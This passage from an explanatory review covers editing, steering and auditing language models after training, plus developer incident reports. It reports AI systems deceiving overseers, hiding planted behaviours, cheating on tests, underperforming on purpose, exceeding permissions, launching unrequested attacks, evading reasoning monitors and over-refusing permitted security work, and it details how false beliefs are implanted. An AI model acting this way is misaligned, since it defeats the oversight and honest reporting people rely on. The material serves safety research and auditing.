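- synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which trained the model with LoRA on 40,000 generated articles, textbook passages and other documents that took the fact for granted, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts.

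The study measured "belief depth", meaning whether the model uses the fact in indirectly related tasks, keeps to it when challenged and represents it internally like a true one. The indirect tasks included writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Facts implanted by prompting or SDF carried over to such tasks, but those implanted by AlphaEdit didn't.

Only SDF held up when the models were challenged. In one test, Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had learned something false and should answer from common sense. In another, a second model argued against the fact for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the fact, while SDF models usually kept to it. Having a 32-billion-weight Qwen3 reason critically for up to 1,200 tokens before answering also made no consistent difference.

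The comparison isn't entirely fair to AlphaEdit, because SDF had far more text to learn from and the researchers had to break up each fact's several paragraphs of background into single-sentence edits for AlphaEdit. The quantity and variety of text may also explain why SDF worked well when further pre-training on Wikipedia articles taught a model little in the earlier experiment on natural disasters. Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents were an important reason for SDF's success.

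SDF is less reliable for facts that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to treat an inverse cube law of gravity as true used the law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The researchers also implanted 20 true and 20 false facts in a smaller Llama and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to tell true statements from false ones. The probe classified most of the implanted falsehoods as false. It failed to flag all of those about events after the model's training data ended, and three of five about recent events before that cutoff, so such a probe can fail to distinguish plausible false facts from real knowledge.

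SDF can also make a model bring up a fact in unrelated answers. The trained models did this until the researchers added the web texts and put a marker at the start of each document. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tests a more flexible version, which trains a model to accept whatever facts its prompt lists. This works better than ordinary prompting, but the model abandons those facts under push-back more easily than a model trained with SDF does.

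### Using internal directions during training

For traits, researchers have had more success with directions among the activations than with individual weights. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which represent traits such as malice or sycophancy. To build one, they have the model answer the same questions under two system prompts, one that asks for the trait and one that asks for its opposite. The vector is the difference between the average activations:

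$$e = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_{+}(q_i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_{-}(q_i)$$

Here $h_{+}(q_i)$ is one layer's activations, averaged over an answer to question $q_i$ that shows the trait, and $h_{-}(q_i)$ is the same average for an answer that doesn't. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the developer uses the layer where the vector has the strongest effect on behaviour.

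Subtracting the vector while the model is in use suppresses the trait. Preventative steering instead adds $\alpha e$ to the activations during fine-tuning, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, and removes it after training. Suppose the training data would push the activations 5 units towards malice. If the vector already supplies 5 units, training doesn't need to change the weights to produce that shift, and the model returns to normal once the vector is removed. If the vector supplies only 3, training changes the weights to produce the other 2.

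Kaczér and colleagues tested this against emergent misalignment in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on four kinds of harmful answers, with and without a vector for "evil".

| Training data | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers on the training subject |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% → 0.1% | 51.6% → 51.3% |
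| Bad legal advice | 25.3% → 1.0% | 22.7% → 3.9% |
| Bad medical advice | 19.8% → 0.2% | 51.7% → 29.7% |
| Bad security advice | 26.3% → 1.8% | 16.8% → 6.2% |

Steering cut misalignment on general questions by 96.6% on average. In three of the four cases, it also reduced what the model learned on the training subject. That is welcome when the training teaches something harmful, but it means the vector can block the lesson itself as well as the side effect. On a harmless task, answering questions in Faroese, the model scored 48.8% after SFT with steering and 41.6% after SFT without it.

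Steering during RL, however, prevented the model from improving. Without steering, RL raised a 3-billion-weight model's score on school mathematics from 66.3% to 90.7%. With weak steering the score ended at 66.0%, and with strong steering at 38.3%. One likely reason is that RL is on-policy, meaning the model learns from answers it generates itself, and the steering vector distorts those answers.

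Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, looked for side effects that ability tests would miss. They trained three models on sycophantic or hallucinated answers, which raised the trait to 89% to 100%. At the strongest steering they tried, hallucination was still at 70% to 95% and sycophancy at 28% to 76%. Steering reduced these traits much less than it reduced emergent misalignment, perhaps because every training example showed the trait, so the model had to learn it to fit the data. The two studies' steering strengths also aren't comparable.

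Changing the strength of steering moved general knowledge scores by at most 2.1 points but changed refusals a great deal. With the hallucination vector, the success rate of harmful requests on one benchmark fell from 61% to 22% for Llama 3.1, and from 72% and 91% to about 5% for the two Qwen models. Training on hallucinated answers had probably weakened refusals, and steering may have largely prevented that. The sycophancy vector had smaller effects, and in every model, scores on at least two of the three safety benchmarks moved in opposite directions. Each result comes from a single run, but Tang and colleagues have good reason to warn that steering can affect safety even when knowledge scores stay steady.

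Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes a direction during training instead of adding one. If $u$ is a vector of length 1 that points along an unwanted concept, CAFT replaces the activations $h$ with

$$h' = h - (h\cdot u)\,u$$

The rest of the network then receives no signal along $u$, so training can't use that concept to fit the data. After training, the developer stops removing the signal. The researchers took candidate directions from the main patterns of variation in the activations or from a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to undo superposition by rewriting activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The researchers then had to judge which directions represented something unwanted.

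In tests on emergent misalignment, CAFT reduced misaligned answers about tenfold without lowering performance on the training task. The model's other abilities would need a separate test. Superposition could cause them to suffer, because removing a direction during training also removes part of every feature that overlaps with it.

A related method, *BLOCK-EM* (2026), leaves the features in place but adds a penalty when training pushes selected features further towards misalignment than in the original model. Other features can change freely. Misalignment can return if training continues for long enough, as one would expect if the behaviour has causes outside the selected set.

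### How much understanding each method needs

These methods differ in how much a developer has to know about the model's internals.

| Method | What the developer needs to know | What researchers know so far |
|---|---|---|
| ROME and its successors | Which layer to change, and which other inputs the change will affect | Suitable layers, mostly by trial; other inputs, only from samples of text |
| SDF | Nothing about the internals | Behavioural tests and probes can check the result |
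| Preventative steering | One direction that controls the trait | Such directions do affect the trait, but can also affect refusals and RL |
| CAFT and BLOCK-EM | All the main features behind the unwanted behaviour | Some of these features, with no guarantee that the list is complete |

Weight editing needs the most detailed knowledge, and even a successful edit doesn't show that researchers have found where a fact is stored. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) points out that ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit and a similar method, PMET, all rely on assumptions about how models store facts. Those assumptions concern simple statements about a subject. A broad ability such as mathematics draws on many facts and procedures, and none of these experiments located such an ability and changed it alone.

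## Studies that compare a model's internals before and after

Model diffing compares a model's internals before and after training to find what changed. It might reveal a problem that nobody thought to test for. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares the idea to version control in software, which shows programmers the edited lines so they don't have to reread the whole program.

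Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that understanding what fine-tuning changed should be easier than understanding a whole model, because fine-tuning usually takes far less compute than pre-training and its effects should be more limited. The analogy with comparing two versions of a program is imperfect, though. A list of edited lines is complete and readable, whereas fine-tuning can shift billions of weights slightly, and researchers have to decide which effects of those shifts to look for.

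### Subtracting one model's activations from the other's

The simplest method is to run the same text through both models and subtract. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues did this with 10,000 random web texts that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions $j$, they averaged the difference at the model's middle layer:

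$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h^{\text{new}}_j(x_i)-h^{\text{old}}_j(x_i)\big)$$

Here $h_j(x_i)$ stands for the activations at position $j$ of text $x_i$, and $N$ is the number of texts. To interpret the resulting vector, the researchers inserted it into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word and checked which words the model produced. They also amplified the vector by adding a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered ordinary requests. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the amplified model mentioned "a cozy cat coffee".

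The study covered 33 fine-tuned models, made from seven base models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had become misaligned after training on bad advice, six played a game in which they hid a word, and one was the model that preferred cats. An agent based on GPT-5 tried to work out what each model had learned, and another model graded its answer from 1 to 5.

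| What the agent could use | Models with grade 2 or higher | Models with grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences and 5 test prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers and 50 test prompts | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 usually required identifying only the general subject, such as cake baking, while a 4 required specific details. So the differences nearly always revealed the subject, but much less often revealed what the model had learned about it.

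The shift is probably a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by assigning a higher probability to cake-related text in every context. When Minder and colleagues removed the shift from three models, all three predicted their training documents less well, and two predicted ordinary web text better.

Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the signal. Adding one web text for every ten synthetic documents reduced it substantially. With equal amounts, the proportion Slocum and colleagues used when they implanted false facts, no agent's average grade rose above 2. One small Llama model also learned the false facts less well when ordinary text was added, which may explain part of the weaker signal. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no detectable trace.

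Averaging also makes widespread changes easier to detect than rare ones. Suppose training shifts the activations by 1 unit in some direction on every text, and unrelated variation has a standard deviation of 1. Averaging over 10,000 texts reduces the variation to about 0.01, so the shift is easy to detect. If the shift occurs on only one text in 1,000, its average is 0.001, which is too small to distinguish from the remaining variation. A model that misbehaves only after a rare trigger could therefore pass this check.

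Comparing the two models' outputs can work better than comparing their activations. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the raw scores that the two models give each token, lists the 100 tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most at each position, and counts which tokens appear most often in these lists across about 1,000 texts. This method found more relevant words than activation differences did, even when the training mix contained twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning text.

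They also tried it on a Llama model with 70 billion weights, which other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models (the models that score answers in RL) and then to hide them. One belief was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate. The most frequent tokens included "chocolate" and pointed to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. Spanish text produced colour words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish, so the result depends on the text a developer chooses. From a word such as "chocolate", an auditor can learn where to look but not what the model believes. Kocher and colleagues already had the list of beliefs to check the tokens against.

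### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder, which Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, extends the sparse autoencoder to two models at once. Leaving out constant terms,

$$h^{\text{base}}\approx\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{base}},\qquad h^{\text{chat}}\approx\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

The number $f_j$ measures how active feature $j$ is on a given text and is the same for the base and chat models. Each model has its own direction $d_j$ for the feature. If the base model's direction has zero length, the feature seems to exist only in the chat model, and researchers had taken such features to be products of chat training.

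Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of the 2-billion-weight Gemma 2 model and found that this inference often fails. The original training method keeps few features active by penalising the length of both directions, and this penalty can produce two artefacts.

A crosscoder's penalty on the length of each feature's direction can shrink that direction to zero for a model that uses the feature. Suppose a feature contributes 1 unit to the chat model's activations and 0.3 to the base model's. If the crosscoder minimises the squared error plus 0.6 times each direction's length, the best lengths are 0.7 for the chat model and 0 for the base model. The feature then looks new in the chat model, although the base model uses it too. The crosscoder can also split one shared concept into two features, one per model, because the penalty is the same for two separate features as for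 one shared feature.

To detect these artefacts, the researchers measured how well each apparently chat-only feature could explain the base model's activations. Most of the 3,176 features failed this test. The researchers also tried BatchTopK, a training method that keeps the most active features and has no penalty on length. Most of its chat-only features passed. They responded to false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings, and various reasons for refusing a request.

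Even this crosscoder captured only part of what chat training had changed. Minder and colleagues fed the base model's activations into the later layers of the chat model and measured the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the chat model's normal ones. Adding the crosscoder's reconstruction of the difference between the two models' activations removed 59% of this divergence over whole answers and 78% over the first nine tokens. Over whole answers, adding only the part of the chat activations that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct removed slightly more, so the crosscoder missed information that affected behaviour at least as much as the information it captured.

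A crosscoder also doesn't show whether a feature is new or is an old one that now responds to different text. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes one partial remedy, which starts with a sparse autoencoder for the base model and continues its training in steps. The autoencoder trains first on activations from the base model processing the fine-tuning data, then from the fine-tuned model processing the original data, and finally from the fine-tuned model processing the fine-tuning data. Comparing the steps helps separate the effect of new text from that of new weights.

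Narrow fine-tuning creates the opposite risk, that a crosscoder misses a real change. Only a limited number of features can be active at once, and common, shared ones reduce the error most. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) therefore reserve 80% of the dictionary for differences and add a loss term that penalises failing to predict them. In ten models with planted changes, they found features that they could strengthen or weaken to alter the planted behaviour. The method needed activations from about 200 million tokens and only matched simple subtraction.

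### The features behind emergent misalignment

The "toxic persona" feature mentioned earlier came from a diffing study at OpenAI. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the internal cause of GPT-4o's misalignment after training on insecure code or bad advice:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the activations of GPT-4o's middle layer.
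2. Run the original and misaligned models on 44 questions that tend to draw out misaligned answers, and pick the 1,000 features whose average activation rose most.
3. Add each of these features to the original model's activations, and keep the ten that cause the most misalignment.
4. Subtract each of the ten from the misaligned models' activations, and check whether their answers improve.

The strongest feature responds to quotations from morally dubious characters and to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Several of the other features respond to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters in pre-training, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, along with their other behaviour.

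The interventions worked in both directions, which makes this better evidence than a correlation. It shows that the features can control misalignment, but not that fine-tuning acts only through them. Different features produced different kinds of misbehaviour, and no single feature matched any misaligned model's pattern of misbehaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports the idea that the characters were already in the model before misaligned fine-tuning. It extracts the relevant directions before that fine-tuning and compares interventions on them with interventions on random directions.

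The feature's activation also rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the behavioural test still showed no misalignment. It rose too in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks but scored zero on the main misalignment test. This is good evidence that internals can reveal a problem that a behavioural test misses, although the researchers already knew which feature to watch.

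Finding an unknown problem would be harder. Wang and colleagues note that they already knew the behaviour, could reproduce it easily and compared models separated by only brief fine-tuning. When they ranked features using the fine-tuning data alone, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. But someone would still have had to pick them out, and the causal test requires a known behaviour to measure. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), most of the features with the largest changes were unrelated to alignment and concerned things such as prompt structure. Among the rest, features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play grew stronger in every model tested, while those for refusal and empathy grew weaker.

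### Distilled models and models trained by RL

Most comparisons so far involve SFT or ordinary chat training. Jiralerspong and Bricken included a distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, and compared it with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Their crosscoder reserves some features for each model, so it can compare models with different designs. With it, they found that the distilled model has a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party.

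The student may have had the censorship feature before distillation, since a separate comparison with Llama found a similar feature in the ordinary Qwen3-8B. Comparing the student with its own starting checkpoint would better test whether it inherited the feature from its teacher. In an artificial test with 102 concepts that only one of the two models had, the crosscoder with reserved features found more of these concepts than the standard one but generally raised more false alarms.

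For RL, Minder and colleagues found similar crosscoder artefacts in models trained for reasoning and medicine, so an apparently new reasoning feature needs the same checks. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) tests the hypothesis that training mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning mechanisms it already has. It tries to rebuild the difference between a base model and a reasoning model from interpretable parts, then measures how much of the reasoning model's performance this recovers. Low recovery would show that the explanation is incomplete, but even high recovery would support it only for the tasks tested. None of these studies compared a merged model with its specialists.

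### Audits for planted behaviours

To test auditing tools, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and see whether an auditor can find it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 such models from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Each had one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests, and had also learned not to confess it. An agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per run.

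The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model. The best tool, which used no internals, raised this to 58.0% by having a second model write many varied openings for the audited model to continue. Tools that read or altered activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confession. They made little difference when the behaviour came from example conversations, and they lowered success by 3 to 4 points after the stronger training. These tools examined one model at a time, so the benchmark provides little evidence about diffing.

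The agent didn't always find the right answer, even when it had useful evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that worked only on the test cases. A sparse autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

Other results also give reason not to rely on internals alone. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that a language model describing behavioural differences did about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders. Kocher and colleagues describe another exercise, in which auditors had to identify models that deliberately underperformed on certain tests. The auditors classified one model in five correctly.

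These tools have found many planted changes, but none has ruled out other changes to the model. Tests with planted behaviours can't rule them out, because researchers score a tool against what they planted and have no complete list of what else training changed. Sheshadri and colleagues note that their agents may also have found problems already in the base model, which makes scoring harder.

A clean audit is therefore weak evidence of safety. Suppose half of all updated models have a hidden harmful behaviour, and an audit finds it 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the probability of a hidden behaviour is 0.21/(0.21 + 0.5), or about 30%. At the average success rate of 22.2% on the hardest *AuditBench* models, the probability would be about 44%. A developer can prove that two checkpoints are identical by comparing the files, but no method described here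 offers a comparable guarantee about behaviour once training has changed the weights.

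## Developers' reports on models they have updated

Most of the evidence about the largest models comes from developers' technical reports, press coverage and system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with a new model. These sources describe training at full scale and its effects on real users, but they seldom include a control, unlike Google DeepMind's study of Gemini's traits. Developers also earn more if a new model looks better than the old one, so their admissions that something got worse are more credible than their claims of improvement, though such admissions don't show what the developers left out.

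### Specialists in released models

Several companies now train specialist models from one checkpoint and combine their skills in a student model by multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD), in which each specialist scores the student's own answers in its domain. Xiaomi introduced the method under that name in its report on MiMo-V2-Flash (2026), a model with 309 billion weights. Xiaomi trained the student using the ratio between the teacher's and the student's probabilities for each token the student generated, along with a reward for good final answers.

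DeepSeek-V4 (2026) used more than ten specialists. DeepSeek replaced the final stage of its earlier post-training, RL on all domains together, with distillation. It compares the student with the teacher on every token in the vocabulary, because an estimate from only the token the student writes is noisy and can make training unstable. Suppose a student gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the teacher gives each 0.5. The gradient of the reverse KL on the first token's raw score is 0.20. The estimate from the written token alone is 0.06 nine times in ten and 1.45 one time in ten. It averages 0.20, but a single update can be far off.

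The full comparison takes a lot of memory because the vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens. DeepSeek therefore stores the teacher's last internal vector at each position, which has only a few thousand numbers, and recomputes the probabilities from it during training. In the Kuaishou experiment, comparing only the written token lowered the recovery rate, which gives DeepSeek's reasoning some independent support.

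Nvidia used an earlier checkpoint of Nemotron 3 Ultra as one of the model's teachers. This helps when later training has weakened an ability that the earlier checkpoint still has. Nvidia gave that reason for a similar step in training the smaller Nemotron-Cascade 2 (2026). There, the best intermediate checkpoint for each domain served as a teacher for the final model, which reversed drops in benchmark scores.

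Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model with 314 billion weights, of which 13.2 billion are active for each token. The company trained a preliminary SFT model solely to find out where it failed, especially in long tasks with tools. It wrote training examples for those failures, then went back to the pre-trained checkpoint and ran SFT again on the enlarged dataset. It trained six specialists from the resulting model by RL, using 13 kinds of automatically checked tasks, and a seventh, for software engineering, by SFT. It then used MOPD to combine all seven into one student.

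Reflection, an American developer, also merges experts by on-policy distillation. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 501 billion weights. The RL stage ran for four weeks on about 10,500 processors and generated over 100 million rollouts. The finished model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. Judging whether merging changed the model's safety would also require the experts' results on the same test.

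To judge what a student lost, readers need to compare its scores with each specialist's. Xiaomi published this comparison for MiMo-V2-Flash. The student matched or slightly beat the best teacher on most benchmarks and fell short on some. The abstract of *Motif 3* instead compares the model with other leading open-weight models. If the specialists were strong enough, a student can do well in that kind of comparison even after losing much of what they knew. Xiaomi's comparison is more informative, but it covers only the benchmarks Xiaomi chose, so it can't rule out losses on harder problems or changes in traits, both of which occurred in the controlled experiments.

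### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew it within days. The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including fresher data and better use of user feedback and ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. One change added an RL reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

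For example, suppose the main reward gives a candid answer 0.6 and a flattering one 0.4, while user ratings give them 0.3 and 0.8. If training adds the ratings to the main reward with a weight of 0.2, the candid answer scores higher, 0.66 to 0.56. With a weight of 0.5, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.80 to 0.75, and RL starts to reinforce flattery.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. To confirm it, the company would have to train several branches from the same checkpoint, each leaving out one of the changes, but it does not report having done this.

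The update passed nearly all of OpenAI's pre-release checks. It did well in automated evaluations and in A/B tests, where the small share of users who received the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before, but none of its release checks tested for it. The company decided that the positive results outweighed the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

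A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because A/B tests measure whether users like the answers. The new reward measured the same thing, so a model trained to please users would tend to do well on both.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use and users' complaints that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery, then began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Afterwards, it said it would treat behavioural issues, such as deception, reliability and personality, as grounds for blocking a release even when metrics looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates.

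### GPT-6 Astra and its shelved successor

A claim that an updated model has improved can depend heavily on the test used, as with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI described it as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and more likely to respect security boundaries. One test imitated an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. It measured how often a model exceeded its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without extra safeguards and GPT-6 Astra in none, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra, Its Most Advanced And Aligned AI Model Yet* (2026).

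By contrast, the UK's AI Security Institute found in its own tests that GPT-6 Astra broke safety rules more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or the older GPT-5.5, as AFP reported in Thanh Niên's *OpenAI hủy công bố mô hình AI vì lo ngại an toàn*. In one scenario, with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off, a pre-release version carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). OpenAI had built its own test around a failure it already knew about, and success there evidently didn't carry over to this scenario.

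OpenAI planned to release an update, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said this was because the model didn't stay sufficiently within its scope and authorisation and didn't communicate well enough about the work it had done. Jain also said the model had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*.

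Press reports went further than these statements. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests didn't accurately disclose its actions. NDTV Profit adds that the model tried to use external tools even when this could create safety risks. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites the *New York Times* for the cancellation. "Deceptive" and Jain's milder wording may describe the same test results. Neither the statements nor these reports give a rate of such behavior for either model, so the size of the regression is unclear.

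The gain and the losses may be connected. If RL rewards a model only for finishing hard tasks, an attempt that succeeds by exceeding the model's permissions gets the same reward as one that stays within them. A model that seldom gives up also encounters more situations where it can continue only by exceeding its permissions. Jain mentioned a trade-off in safety and alignment, but OpenAI hasn't publicly said what caused these particular changes.

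### What OpenAI reports about GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1. It had paused training of some capable models before shelving GPT-6.1, NDTV Profit noted at the time. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI had resumed this training only shortly before GPT-6.2 came out, after cutting off the models' internet access.

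It is less clear what happened to GPT-6.1's base model. Bloomberg calls GPT-6.2 a new version of Astra but doesn't report which checkpoint it came from. OpenAI could have trained GPT-6.1 further to correct its faults, repeated the post-training from the same base model, or started again from GPT-6 Astra. The first option would mean that further training can remove such faults, while either of the others would mean that OpenAI had found it easier to discard the faulty checkpoint than to correct it.

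The table compares GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, the last version users had. The gains in the first two rows come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The rest comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as summarised in Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) and quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

| Area | Change from GPT-6 Astra |
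|---|---|
| Multistep professional work | 5.2 points higher, at less than a third of the cost |
| Scientific work in a terminal | 9 points higher, at less than a third of the cost |
| Exploiting recent browser flaws | 53.5% of attempts succeeded, up from 31.5% |
| Most alignment tests | Similar |
| Reporting obstacles it met | Omits them more often |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Weaker in early tests |
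| Awareness of being tested | More signs of it |
| Evading monitors that read its reasoning | Better in some tests |
| Permitted cybersecurity work | Less useful, because it refuses more |

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 partly because of how the model reported its work. GPT-6.2 is still worse than GPT-6 Astra at one part of that reporting, which is telling users about obstacles, and Infobae reports that OpenAI is investigating the cause. GPT-6.2 may well be better than GPT-6.1 at this, but the published comparison is with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI responded to the weaker jailbreak resistance by making the model refuse more high-risk requests, which partly explains the worse result in the last row of the table.

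The similar scores on alignment tests offer limited reassurance, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Suppose two versions both misbehave in 10% of ordinary cases and never in cases they recognise as tests. If the older version recognises half of the tests, it misbehaves in 5% of all tests. If the newer one recognises 80%, it misbehaves in only 2%, so it scores better even though users would see no difference. thezvi argues for similar reasons that equal scores mean OpenAI is losing ground on alignment.

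The same problem could affect tests of ability. According to thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra on some of OpenAI's biology tests, while Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements. Thezvi suspects that the model recognised OpenAI's tests and deliberately underperformed. But the evaluators used different tasks, which could also explain the disagreement.

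Earlier cards report similar trade-offs. According to the newsletter Transformer, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra was much harder to monitor than previous models and could alter its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information. GPT-6.2 was harder still to monitor. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports increases in two kinds of misaligned behaviour: the model was better at concealing sabotage in tests, and it sometimes took risky actions without asking when it operated a computer. Anthropic judged that neither increase was serious enough to affect the release. GPT-6.1 had a fault similar to the second, which suggests that exceeding permissions is a general risk when developers train models to act more independently.

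### Testing before release and going back

OpenAI caught GPT-6.1's faults before release because, after the summer's incidents, it was testing whether models stayed within their permissions. It missed GPT-4o's sycophancy because none of its release tests measured it. Comparing each candidate with the previous version helps only with behaviours that someone has chosen to measure. Before GPT-4o's launch, only the expert testers noticed anything odd, and they couldn't say exactly what was wrong. Such an impression is a good reason to delay a release while someone designs a test for it.

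Testing a combined update is also different from testing each change separately. Five changes can be combined in 32 ways, including the version with none of them, and nobody will train and test all 32 at full scale. But a developer can at least test the final combination for every fault that any of the changes could plausibly cause.

A model that passes every test can still fail in rare cases. If a model misbehaves with probability $p$ in each independent test, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives $p \approx 3/n$, so a model with no failures in 100 tests could still fail about 3% of the time. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users when OpenAI updated GPT-4o. If each user had one conversation a week, a fault that appears once in 100,000 conversations would occur 5,000 times a week. By the same formula, ruling out a rate that high would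 take about 300,000 tests without a failure.

Reverting to an earlier checkpoint is the most dependable way to fix a fault, because it restores the old weights exactly and doesn't require anyone to understand the cause. But users also lose the update's improvements, and reverting can't undo advice the faulty model has already given. The earlier version may have faults of its own. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, users stayed with GPT-6 Astra, which the AI Security Institute had found to break safety rules more often than older models.

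Rollback also works only while the developer controls every copy. OpenAI could replace GPT-4o in a day because the model ran on servers it controlled. DeepSeek-V4, MiMo-V2-Flash and Beam are open-weight models that anyone can download. Their developers can publish a corrected version but can't make users switch to it.
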